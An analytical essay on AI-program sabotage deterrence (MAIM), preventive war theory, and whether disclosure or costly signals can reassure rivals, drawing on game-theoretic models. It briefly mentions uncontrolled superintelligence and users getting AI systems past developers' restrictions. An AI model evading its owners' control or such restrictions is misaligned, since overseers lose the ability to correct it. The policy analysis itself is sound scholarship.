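# Disclosure as protection for states that fear an attack on their AI programs

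## Why a rival might attack an AI program

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some strategists expect this to create an old security problem, in which rivals may attack a state that seems about to gain overwhelming power. A government that fears such an attack on its AI program can hide the program so that rivals don't know what to strike. It can also harden the program by guarding or burying the buildings, spreading the work over many sites and tightening computer security. Or it can reveal the program's scale and purpose, hoping rivals will conclude that they don't need to attack. Disclosure here means any information a state chooses to give about its own program, whether or not the recipient can check it.

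These options conflict. A state cannot reassure its rivals about a program it keeps secret, but if it describes the program in detail, it also helps an attacker choose targets. The best option depends on what the rival fears and what it could do in response.

### The basic terms

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a long computation in which software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to fit a mass of data. The computing power for this, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centers, large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. An attacker can therefore bomb the data centers or cut them off, corrupt the training run, or cancel the developer's lead without damaging anything by stealing the weights.

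Rivals most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state with such a lead would be nearly certain to win a confrontation but might still suffer considerable damage, for instance if some of the loser's nuclear weapons survived. A state could therefore have good reasons to leave a rival alone even if it had the power to crush it.

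A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an attack that the rival is about to launch. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, makes this distinction in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not. Much writing on AI uses "pre-emptive" for both. Attacking a data center because of what its model might make possible in two years would be preventive.

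Deterrence means persuading a rival that an attack would fail or do it too much harm, while reassurance means persuading it that it is safe to leave you alone. Mueller treats both as ways to influence the same decision, because a leader who considers an attack compares it with the future he expects if he does nothing. His example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Threats did not deter them because they expected peace to be even worse.

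### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

The best-known case for expecting attacks on AI programs is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose that states can deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

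The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all of its owner's later military research. In the milder case, the owner would get weapons that overwhelm an opponent while leaving its nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. In the more serious case, the owner could neutralize the deterrent itself, because AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by staying hidden, or make possible a defence that stops any retaliation.

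A lead of a few months would not ordinarily justify such fears, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it could if the leader hands AI research over to AI, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival that was slightly behind would fall far behind.

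The recursion also frightens rivals because its owner may lose control of the result. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. A rival therefore has grounds for alarm whether the program succeeds or fails. This complicates the case for disclosure, because a government can convince everyone of its peaceful intentions without showing that it can control what it is building.

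Then comes the claim that rivals could act on their fear. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures:

- espionage against developers' offices, devices and internal messages;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with data, weights or chips so that the finished model disappoints;
- open cyberattacks on data centers, their cooling or nearby power plants;
- physical strikes on the same targets;
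- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs are especially attractive because training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck. Protection is also slow and expensive. Data centers above ground currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. The paper estimates that building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during construction. Hardening can also provoke an attack. The paper argues that even rumours that a rival is fortifying its data centers could raise fears of a bid for dominance. It recommends that states agree not to fortify them.

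Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that can credibly threaten sabotage can demand inspections and other forms of transparency, so it need not rely on espionage alone to judge whether a project is dangerous. The threatened state has a motive to agree, because most data centers run ordinary commercial services and an attacker who cannot tell which ones matter may hit them all. This is the strongest reason in the paper for a government to open up its program. But it assumes that the rival would spare a project that passed inspection, and the paper gives little reason to count on that.

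### Would a rival expect to be dominated?

Delaney later restated the argument as three premises, with his own odds for each: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, China will then attack, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, though the logic fits any pair of rivals. He thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China because Russia has no other way to compete.

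He gives the first premise about a 70 percent chance of being true. It requires a large gap in capability between the two countries, and Chinese leaders would have to see the gap coming. Peter Wildeford and Delaney had earlier questioned the gap in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They put China only about six months behind and noted that it could probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn such a small lead into an overwhelming one. They say that most frontier AI companies plan for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

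James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes a different part of the premise. He argues that even a very capable AI could not make its owner confident that a first strike would disarm well-deployed nuclear forces. Nobody could test such an operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivery, such as bombs smuggled into ports. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI would lose a lot but would not face conquest, so it would have little reason to attack in desperation.

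His argument about capabilities is persuasive, but it is less useful for predicting what leaders will do, since they may not share his confidence. As Mueller points out, the pace and effects of AI matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

The most recent assessment of what the American and Chinese governments believe is *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written early in 2026 by Michael Mazarr of RAND, who favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of sabotage. He found that neither government yet seemed to reason as the theory of mutual sabotage predicts, even though both sides were investing at breakneck speed. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there. Chinese experts, on most accounts, saw a gradual contest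 in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model, and they did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither side would face a single moment of danger, but he concedes that one clear threshold could change either government's outlook.

### Would it attack, and would the attack work?

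Delaney's second premise, which he considers about 60 percent likely, requires that the rival be willing to risk war, not just afraid, and that its attacks delay the program by at least six months. Wildeford and Delaney doubt both conditions. A 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even cyber sabotage might risk nuclear war. The attack might also achieve little, because the victim can rebuild data centers and move a training run elsewhere. Mazarr goes further, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

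That objection applies mainly to open, large-scale strikes. Covert sabotage is cheaper, and the difficulty of attributing it, which critics cite against mutual sabotage as a stable system, leaves the target more exposed. Wildeford and Delaney list uncertain attribution among the ways AI deterrence falls short of nuclear deterrence, and Mueller observes that threats of retaliation do little to stop an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The attacker may gain little, however, because the attacks that are easiest to conceal also tend to do less damage.

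The critics' other main objection is that a rival might never have an obvious occasion to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI capability grows gradually as the leader adds chips and lengthens training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors unaided, is a clear enough line. They add that vague lines can also deter, since no state has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. In their scheme, a state sabotages a project because it is threatening, not in response to an earlier attack, and the sabotage can discourage such projects even if nobody learns who did it.

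A rival must still find out when the line has been reached, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the original paper allows. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to strike early or by mistake, but they blame the race itself and not their proposal. Wherever the blame lies, if rivals might strike because they cannot see what a state is doing, a state that keeps its AI program secret may be making an attack on itself more likely.

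A rival also has reasons not to attack. China might let the United States bear the cost of going first and then copy the results. Mueller remarks that espionage would then serve China better than bombs. Delaney lists the same strategy among the reasons against an attack, but cautions that China's smaller supply of chips might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

The third premise, that the United States would give way, also gets 60 percent. It holds only if the American government fears a great war more than it wants supremacy, and believes the Chinese threat. Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman had objected that even a credible threat might not stop a determined state, because it would lose its program whether it stopped or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push such a state towards less alarming methods and force it to spend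 on protection.

Delaney's figures multiply to about 25 percent for the full theory, in which threats or acts of sabotage delay superintelligence by six months or more. For a government worried about being attacked, the relevant number is about 42 percent, which comes from multiplying only the first two premises, because the third concerns how the victim responds. These are only one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can doubt that mutual sabotage would work as a system and still think serious sabotage quite likely.

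Other estimates are lower. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, estimates that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state seems more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The program in danger could therefore be the one that is catching up, and its government would have to reassure a stronger rival rather than a weaker one.

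### Why perceived danger is enough

Disclosure can matter even if the sceptics are right about the technology. An attack requires only that the rival's leaders believe that a program threatens them, that they can damage it, and that waiting would be worse. The other side partly controls the facts behind each belief. Mueller therefore counts transparency among the tools of reassurance. He recommends that Washington and Beijing talk about shared AI risks and that a leading state avoid overselling the military benefits of its AI. He doubts that a government can prevent such overselling, because companies seeking investment have every reason to exaggerate and get more attention than the government does.

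A rival wants to know both the present facts about the leading state's AI program and what that state will do once nobody can restrain it. The second is harder to establish, and in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Delaney also warns that openness may not lower the risk of war, because a country that learns more about an adversary's AI may discover that it has more to fear than it thought.

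## What disclosure can change in an attacker's decision

A government that is considering an attack on a rival's AI program has to judge how dangerous the program is, whether an attack would stop it, and how much the attack would cost. A simple rule combines these judgments. The government attacks when

q × s × L > C

where

- q is its belief, as a probability, that the program is a bid for dominance;
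- s is the chance that an attack stops the program;
- L is the loss it expects if the other state comes to dominate it;
- C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

The rule is an illustration. No government decides on war with a formula like this, and the numbers that follow are only examples.

Suppose L is 100, C is 15 and s is 0.5. An attack is then worthwhile if q exceeds 15 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.30. A rival that puts q at 0.4 expects an attack to spare it a loss of 20 at a cost of 15, so it attacks. If the other government can show that its data centers mostly serve ordinary customers, and the rival lowers its estimate of q to 0.2, it expects an attack to spare it only 10 and holds back. But honest disclosure can also provoke an attack. If a rival that starts at 0.2 learns that the program is much further ahead than it thought, it may raise its estimate to 0.4 and attack.

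A government often can't predict how a rival will interpret what it reveals. If the rival reasons consistently, its present belief is an average of the beliefs it might hold after learning more, so it cannot expect new evidence to lower q on average. Suppose q starts at 0.4, and an inspection would leave it at 0.2 two times out of three and at 0.8 the third time. Without the inspection the rival is sure to attack, and with it the risk falls to one in three. Now suppose q starts at 0.2, and an inspection would leave it at 0.1 three times out of four and at 0.5 otherwise. The inspection then raises the risk of attack from zero to one in four. Openness therefore tends to reduce the risk from a rival that already leans towards attacking, but to increase it from a rival that doesn't. A government that knows its own program is harmless can expect better odds than these, provided the rival believes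 the evidence.

Disclosure can also affect the rest of the rule. Revealing where the chips are may help an attacker and raise s, while proof that the work would continue elsewhere may lower s.

### Private information and broken promises

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. Each then expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main explanations for why states still fight when such deals are available. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

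A state knows more than its opponent about its own forces and its willingness to fight. It could share this private information, but the opponent knows that it would gain by exaggerating. Fearon proves that in a simple bargaining model, an announcement a state can make without sacrificing anything does not change the risk of war, because the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears.

His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, because Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known what he knew, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japanese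 boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Japan needed its opponent to think it was stronger, while a state that fears an attack on its AI program may need its rival to think the program is smaller or less advanced than the rival now believes. Both face the difficulty of changing an opponent's estimate. If the rival is wrong about the facts and the state can show it the truth, disclosure removes the reason for war.

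A commitment problem can lead to war even if neither state is wrong about anything. Fearon describes a state that will soon be weaker than its opponent. The rising state wants to avoid an attack and can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion later, because the peace it would have to accept may be bad enough to make fighting now seem better. Fearon also assumes that both states understand each other's motives perfectly, so this can happen even if the rising state isn't especially greedy or dishonest.

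Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Let d be the share of the disputed prize that war destroys, and let Δ be the amount by which the declining state's chance of winning will fall if it waits. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold for Δ is 0.25. A state that expects its chance of winning to drop from 50 to 30 percent will make a deal, while one that expects a drop to 20 percent will fight. Both sides know every number in this calculation, so further disclosure cannot change the outcome.

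Learning more about an opponent can even bring war closer, as Powell shows with Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Britain went to war knowing more about its opponent than it had when it was making concessions.

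Delaney applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence. He thinks the commitment problem contributes more to the risk of war, because he doubts that anything the leading state says beforehand could bind it afterwards.

### Why a coming shift in power need not lead to war

The two problems usually occur together, so disclosure has some value even where a commitment problem exists. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger, and Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Yet he doubts that fear of Russia alone caused the war. The fear made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis where governments were also misjudging one another's readiness to fight. With better information, the governments might have avoided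 war even though the fear remained.

A rising state can also reduce the shift in power itself. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack it. Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) gives demilitarized zones and abandoned armament programs as examples. The equivalent for AI would be to cap a program or share its results. Disclosure would then play a supporting role by showing the rival that the limit is real.

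*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, neither state is sure whether their goals conflict. The declining state contains the rising one by limited means short of war, so a hostile rising state has less to gain from pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour is then informative enough to avert a preventive war, even if the shift in power is large. Rational states fight such wars only when they know that their goals are incompatible. This weakens Powell's conclusion for pairs of states that are still unsure of each other, as the United States and China arguably are. However, models of signalling usually assume that a state's aims stay the same, and overwhelming power might change them.

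Rivals have sometimes accepted large shifts in power without going to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but a list of wars leaves out the shifts that did not lead to one. Britain lost its leading position to the United States in the twentieth century without a war. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, or later to stop the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership let the Soviet Union break up by 1991 without a major war.

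These outcomes probably had different causes. Britain could expect to live fairly comfortably under American leadership, so L was small. An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably have started another major war in Europe, so C was large. The Soviet bomb program was secret, so disclosure cannot explain why the Americans did not attack it. A rival may accept a program because it has little to lose or because the consequences of attacking would be too severe, regardless of what it believes about the program's purpose.

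### When a rival cannot tell whether a state is arming

In Powell's model, the shift in power happens without any government choosing it, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. An AI program built to achieve dominance would be such an investment, so the threat of an attack could discourage a government from starting one.

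In their basic model, one state decides whether to pay for new military power. The other may or may not detect the investment, and then decides whether to attack before the new power arrives. If detection is certain, the first state doesn't invest, because it would pay for the weapons and then be attacked. If the investment might go undetected, the first state is tempted to arm in secret, so that its rival finds out only after the new power is in place. The rival knows this and may attack even if it has detected nothing. It can't always wait for evidence, because the first state would then risk arming.

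The effect of better detection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the new weapons would shift 30 from the rival to the state that builds them, a preventive war would cost 15, and the weapons cost 6. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's proofs then give these results:

| Chance that the rival detects arming | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against a state that had not armed |
|---|---|---|
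| 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 69% | 11% |
| 80% or more | 0% | none |

Better detection steadily reduces the number of wars fought by mistake, but the total risk of war hardly falls until detection reaches 80 percent, when it drops to zero. At that point a state that arms has only a one-in-five chance of keeping a gain worth 30. Its expected gain is therefore 6, which is no more than the weapons cost, so it doesn't arm. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the pattern suggests that a small increase in openness may do little to reduce the risk, especially if the rival still thinks a large program could escape its notice.

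In the model, transparency protects an innocent state because its rival stops attacking on suspicion. A state that does want a decisive lead gets no protection, since peace in the model depends on its abandoning the attempt. Disclosure could therefore protect an AI program that an informed rival would tolerate, but it would expose one that the rival has good reason to stop.

AI fits the model imperfectly, because detection in the model means clear proof that the other state is arming. A large data center is easy to find, but finding it proves little about its purpose, since the same chips can serve customers or train an AI system for military research. A rival may see almost everything a state has built and still not know whether that state is seeking dominance.

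### Matching the disclosure to the fear

The belief q combines several questions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, separates three of them. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states' independence.

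Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the program will achieve it if so, and a 70 percent chance that its owner would then use it to dominate others. Their product, q, is about 0.39, which is high enough for the rival to attack in the base case. If disclosure reduces any one of the three by a third, q falls to about 0.26 and the rival holds back. A government therefore doesn't have to change the rival's mind on all three points. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance doesn't have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

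Disclosing a program's scale, such as the number of chips or the electricity they use, helps rivals judge whether the program could produce a decisive lead at all. This works best for a state whose program is smaller than its rivals fear. If the program is enormous, disclosure may only confirm their suspicions.

Information about progress shows how capable the latest models are and how quickly they are improving. It can correct an exaggerated estimate, but it is also the disclosure most likely to provoke an attack if the state really is far ahead. It also goes out of date quickly, so a rival that learns in January that a model cannot do independent weapons research will want an update in June.

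Evidence about purpose, such as who uses the computing power and for what, helps a rival judge whether the program is a bid for dominance or an ordinary business. But a general-purpose model can be put to other uses later. Patell and Guest observe that even if a state kept its AI away from weapons, the AI's contributions to ordinary science could produce technologies that would help the state overpower a rival. Proof that a program is commercial today therefore reassures a rival only about the near future.

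Future intentions are the hardest to disclose because they are not yet facts. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. A state's behaviour while others can still restrain it may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, and its aims may change as new leaders take office or as dominance comes within reach. A government can publish its plans and laws, but a rival can only infer from them what a future government would do. The other disclosures mainly address private information, whereas this one faces the commitment problem. It may require costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take.

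### Delay, several rivals and an unknown result

Under the rule, an attack either stops a program for good or fails, but most attacks on an AI program would at best delay it. If a year's delay would let the rival catch up enough to cut its expected loss from 100 to 60, a successful attack would save the rival only 40. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 0.75.

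Debs and Monteiro extend their model to attacks that remove the other state's ability to arm for a limited number of periods. If the target will arm again as soon as it can, and both sides are patient, the attacker compares its loss per period from the shift in power with the cost of war divided by the number of periods of delay plus one. If the cost of war is 15 and the delay is one period, attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise lose more than 7.5 per period. With a delay of four periods, the threshold falls to 3. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object more broadly that the commitment explanation doesn't specify how fighting solves the problem. If the loser can rebuild, the same fear returns after the war.

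Delay weakens the case for bombing more than the case for covert sabotage. If the rival loses only 3 by launching a cyberattack and would also avoid a loss of 40 if it worked, the threshold for q falls to 0.15. A disclosure that lowered q from 0.8 to 0.2 would then rule out an open strike but leave sabotage attractive, so a government could prevent a war and still lose its training run.

Rivals may also react differently to the same information. One that expects to lose 100 from the program but only 8 from attacking needs a q of just 0.16 to attack, so a disclosure that lowers q to 0.2 reassures a more cautious neighbour but not this rival. Proof that a program is entirely commercial may also calm a state that fears a disarming strike but alarm one whose economy depends on competing with the program. But each rival may hope that another will take on the burden of attacking, which makes an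 attack by any one of them less likely.

A state may also be unsure what its own program will produce, since training runs are hard to predict. Fearon uses the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If so, complete openness would bring a rival's estimate to the developers' own and no lower. Suppose the developers privately see a 35 percent chance that their next model will give their country a decisive lead, and expect the government to use it. Telling a rival everything they know would then raise its estimate from 20 percent to above the threshold.

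Fearon accepts that real analysts may disagree even when they have the same facts, because the world is complicated and people reason about it differently. Experts who share the same data about an AI program could still disagree about whether it will soon be able to improve itself. A government could therefore be completely open and sincerely believe that its rival could safely leave the program alone, and the rival could study the same evidence and decide to attack.

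## When a disclosure is believed

A government's disclosures about its AI program can lower a rival's fear only if the rival believes them. The rival has reason to be sceptical, because a government seeking dominance would also want to look harmless. What the rival should believe depends on whether the disclosure is cheap talk, a costly signal or checkable evidence.

Cheap talk is a statement that a state loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. An example is a foreign minister privately assuring an ambassador that his country's AI is for medicine and business. A costly signal is an act whose drawbacks would outweigh its benefits for a state with hostile aims. Checkable evidence is information that the recipient, or someone it trusts, can confirm, such as the number of chips in a building that inspectors can enter. One act can combine several of these. A government that opens a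 data center to inspectors provides evidence about the chips inside, and also accepts a drawback by exposing the site to spies.

Cheap talk is sometimes credible. Fearon's proof that it doesn't change the risk of war comes from a simple model of bargaining. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models a threatened state that can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. A state that declares hostile intentions risks provoking these reactions, so its declaration can change what others believe. A determined state may even hide its intentions and end up in a war that revealing them would have prevented. But a promise of peace doesn't provoke these reactions, so it is easier to fake than a threat.

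### From job applicants to governments

The theory of costly signals comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. He assumed that education makes nobody more productive. A degree can still identify the able applicants if studying is harder for less able people, who don't get one because a better salary isn't worth the extra effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), credits Spence with showing that informed people may have incentives to take observable, costly actions to convey what they know.

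The political scientist Robert Jervis noticed in 1970 that governments often send signals that seem to involve too little sacrifice to convince anyone. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), Jervis thought that President Kennedy's measures in the 1961 Berlin crisis required little sacrifice and hardly improved America's military position. He expected recipients to discount such signals at least partly.

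Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a message credible. A leader can sink costs by paying for something immediately, such as mobilising troops, or tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word. Tying hands usually relies on audience costs, the punishment he can expect from voters or other governments. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed it in the 1950s. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling, which reveals what a state already wants, from commitment, which changes what it will have reason to do later. Scholars had often confused the two.

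Fearon was mainly interested in leaders who want to look ready to fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks how a state can show that it is safe to cooperate with. It might, for instance, withdraw forces from a border even though a hostile neighbour could take advantage. Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The result may not hold for states that fear conquest, because laboratory participants face much lower stakes.

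### A signal that works and one that fails

Suppose that a peaceful state loses 5 by disclosing how it uses its AI, mainly in commercial secrets. A dominance-seeking state would lose 40 from the same disclosure, because it would also have to give up or redesign the military projects that the disclosure would expose. Avoiding an attack is worth 20 to the peaceful state, so it discloses and has a net gain of 15.

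If avoiding an attack is worth 30 to the dominance-seeking state, disclosure would leave it 10 worse off, so it stays silent. The rival can then tell the two kinds of state apart. If it initially saw a 40 percent chance that the program was a bid for dominance, it lowers that to zero when the state discloses and raises it to 100 percent when the state stays silent.

If avoiding an attack is worth 100 to the dominance-seeking state, its net gain from disclosing is 60. It therefore imitates the peaceful state by disclosing, and the rival learns nothing. The rival's belief that it faces a dominance-seeking state stays at 40 percent, above the 30 percent at which it attacks in the base case of the attack rule. Since disclosure no longer prevents an attack, the peaceful state has no reason to disclose either.

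Raising the cost of disclosure for every state would not help. An extra cost of 61 would bring the dominance-seeking state's total to 101 and deter it, but the peaceful state would then face a cost of 66 for something it values at 20. A signal can distinguish the two states only if most of its cost falls on the dominance-seeking one.

### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They borrow Quek's scheme, which sorts signals by when a state takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what the state does later.

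| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Over time | None | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Chips held abroad as a deposit |

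Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The threat came at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. High costs of every kind made the threat more credible, but only reducible costs did so when low. These results are about threats rather than assurances, which Patell and Guest find are harder to make credible when a state may soon have overwhelming power.

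Sunk costs show why. In Patell and Guest's model, war costs the leading state c, whether it is restrained or aggressive. A restrained state would therefore accept a sunk cost of up to c to prevent an attack, while an aggressive state would accept up to c + V, where V is its gain from dominance. If c is 20 and V is 80, the limits are 20 and 100. A sunk cost that is equal for both states can never separate them, because any amount that deters the aggressive state also deters the restrained one. This is the reverse of Kydd's condition, because the aggressive state has more to gain from winning its rival's trust. The disclosure that cost 5 and 40 could separate the two states only because the costs were unequal.

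Installment costs have the same weakness, since an aggressive state would keep paying them until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Another problem, Quek points out, is that a state may stop paying unless something else binds it to continue. He estimates that an American nuclear base in Europe, for example, costs about $260 million a year to maintain.

Tying hands can work even when the rival learns nothing about a state's aims because an aggressive state may make the same promise as a restrained one. The aggressive state will keep the promise if breaking it costs at least V, or 80 in the example. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could cost that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant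 state might no longer care about those dealings. Patell and Guest think that some cost would remain, because a country might rather lead through prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too small to secure the promise by itself.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, which don't rely on voters or foreign governments to punish anyone. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a problem with ordinary deposits, which is that a state could get its money back and then attack. But the chips would still have to be worth at least as much to the United States as dominance, and a state with very powerful AI might retake them by force. Patell and Guest say that Washington is very unlikely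 to accept such an arrangement today.

### When power and intentions change

A signal sent today has to convince a rival about a future in which the sender is much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties may no longer deter the sender by then, because powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a sum enormous today would hardly matter.

The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change. Suppose a rival is sure that the present government is restrained, but thinks there is a probability p that it will turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. If an attack would certainly stop the program, the rival holds back only when

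p ≤ C ÷ L

where C is its cost of attacking and L is its loss if the other state dominates it. With C at 15 and L at 100, it tolerates a 15 percent chance. If it expects a 5 percent chance of such a change each year, the total is about 14 percent over three years and 19 percent over four. Even a perfectly convincing signal would then fail to protect a program that was four years from success. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help by giving the rival fresh evidence of the government's aims. That would let the rival wait, provided it could still act if the evidence changed.

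A foreclosure guarantee would address both problems by making it very difficult or impossible for a state to use its AI to overpower others. Developers could remove dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design devastating new weapons, or train the AI to refuse to use them even on its owner's orders. Neither method is reliable yet, because users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The guarantee would also have to cover any successor the AI helped to build, and the rival would have to be sure that no other powerful system existed.

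Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons need a way to detect an attack, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. The owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapons, while an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that switches itself off when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to fool because it only has to detect the missile's location.

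More practical measures provide weaker assurance. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Some steps could backfire. If the Pentagon promised closer oversight of secret weapons programs that use AI, a rival might be reassured, but it might also conclude that such weapons were on the way.

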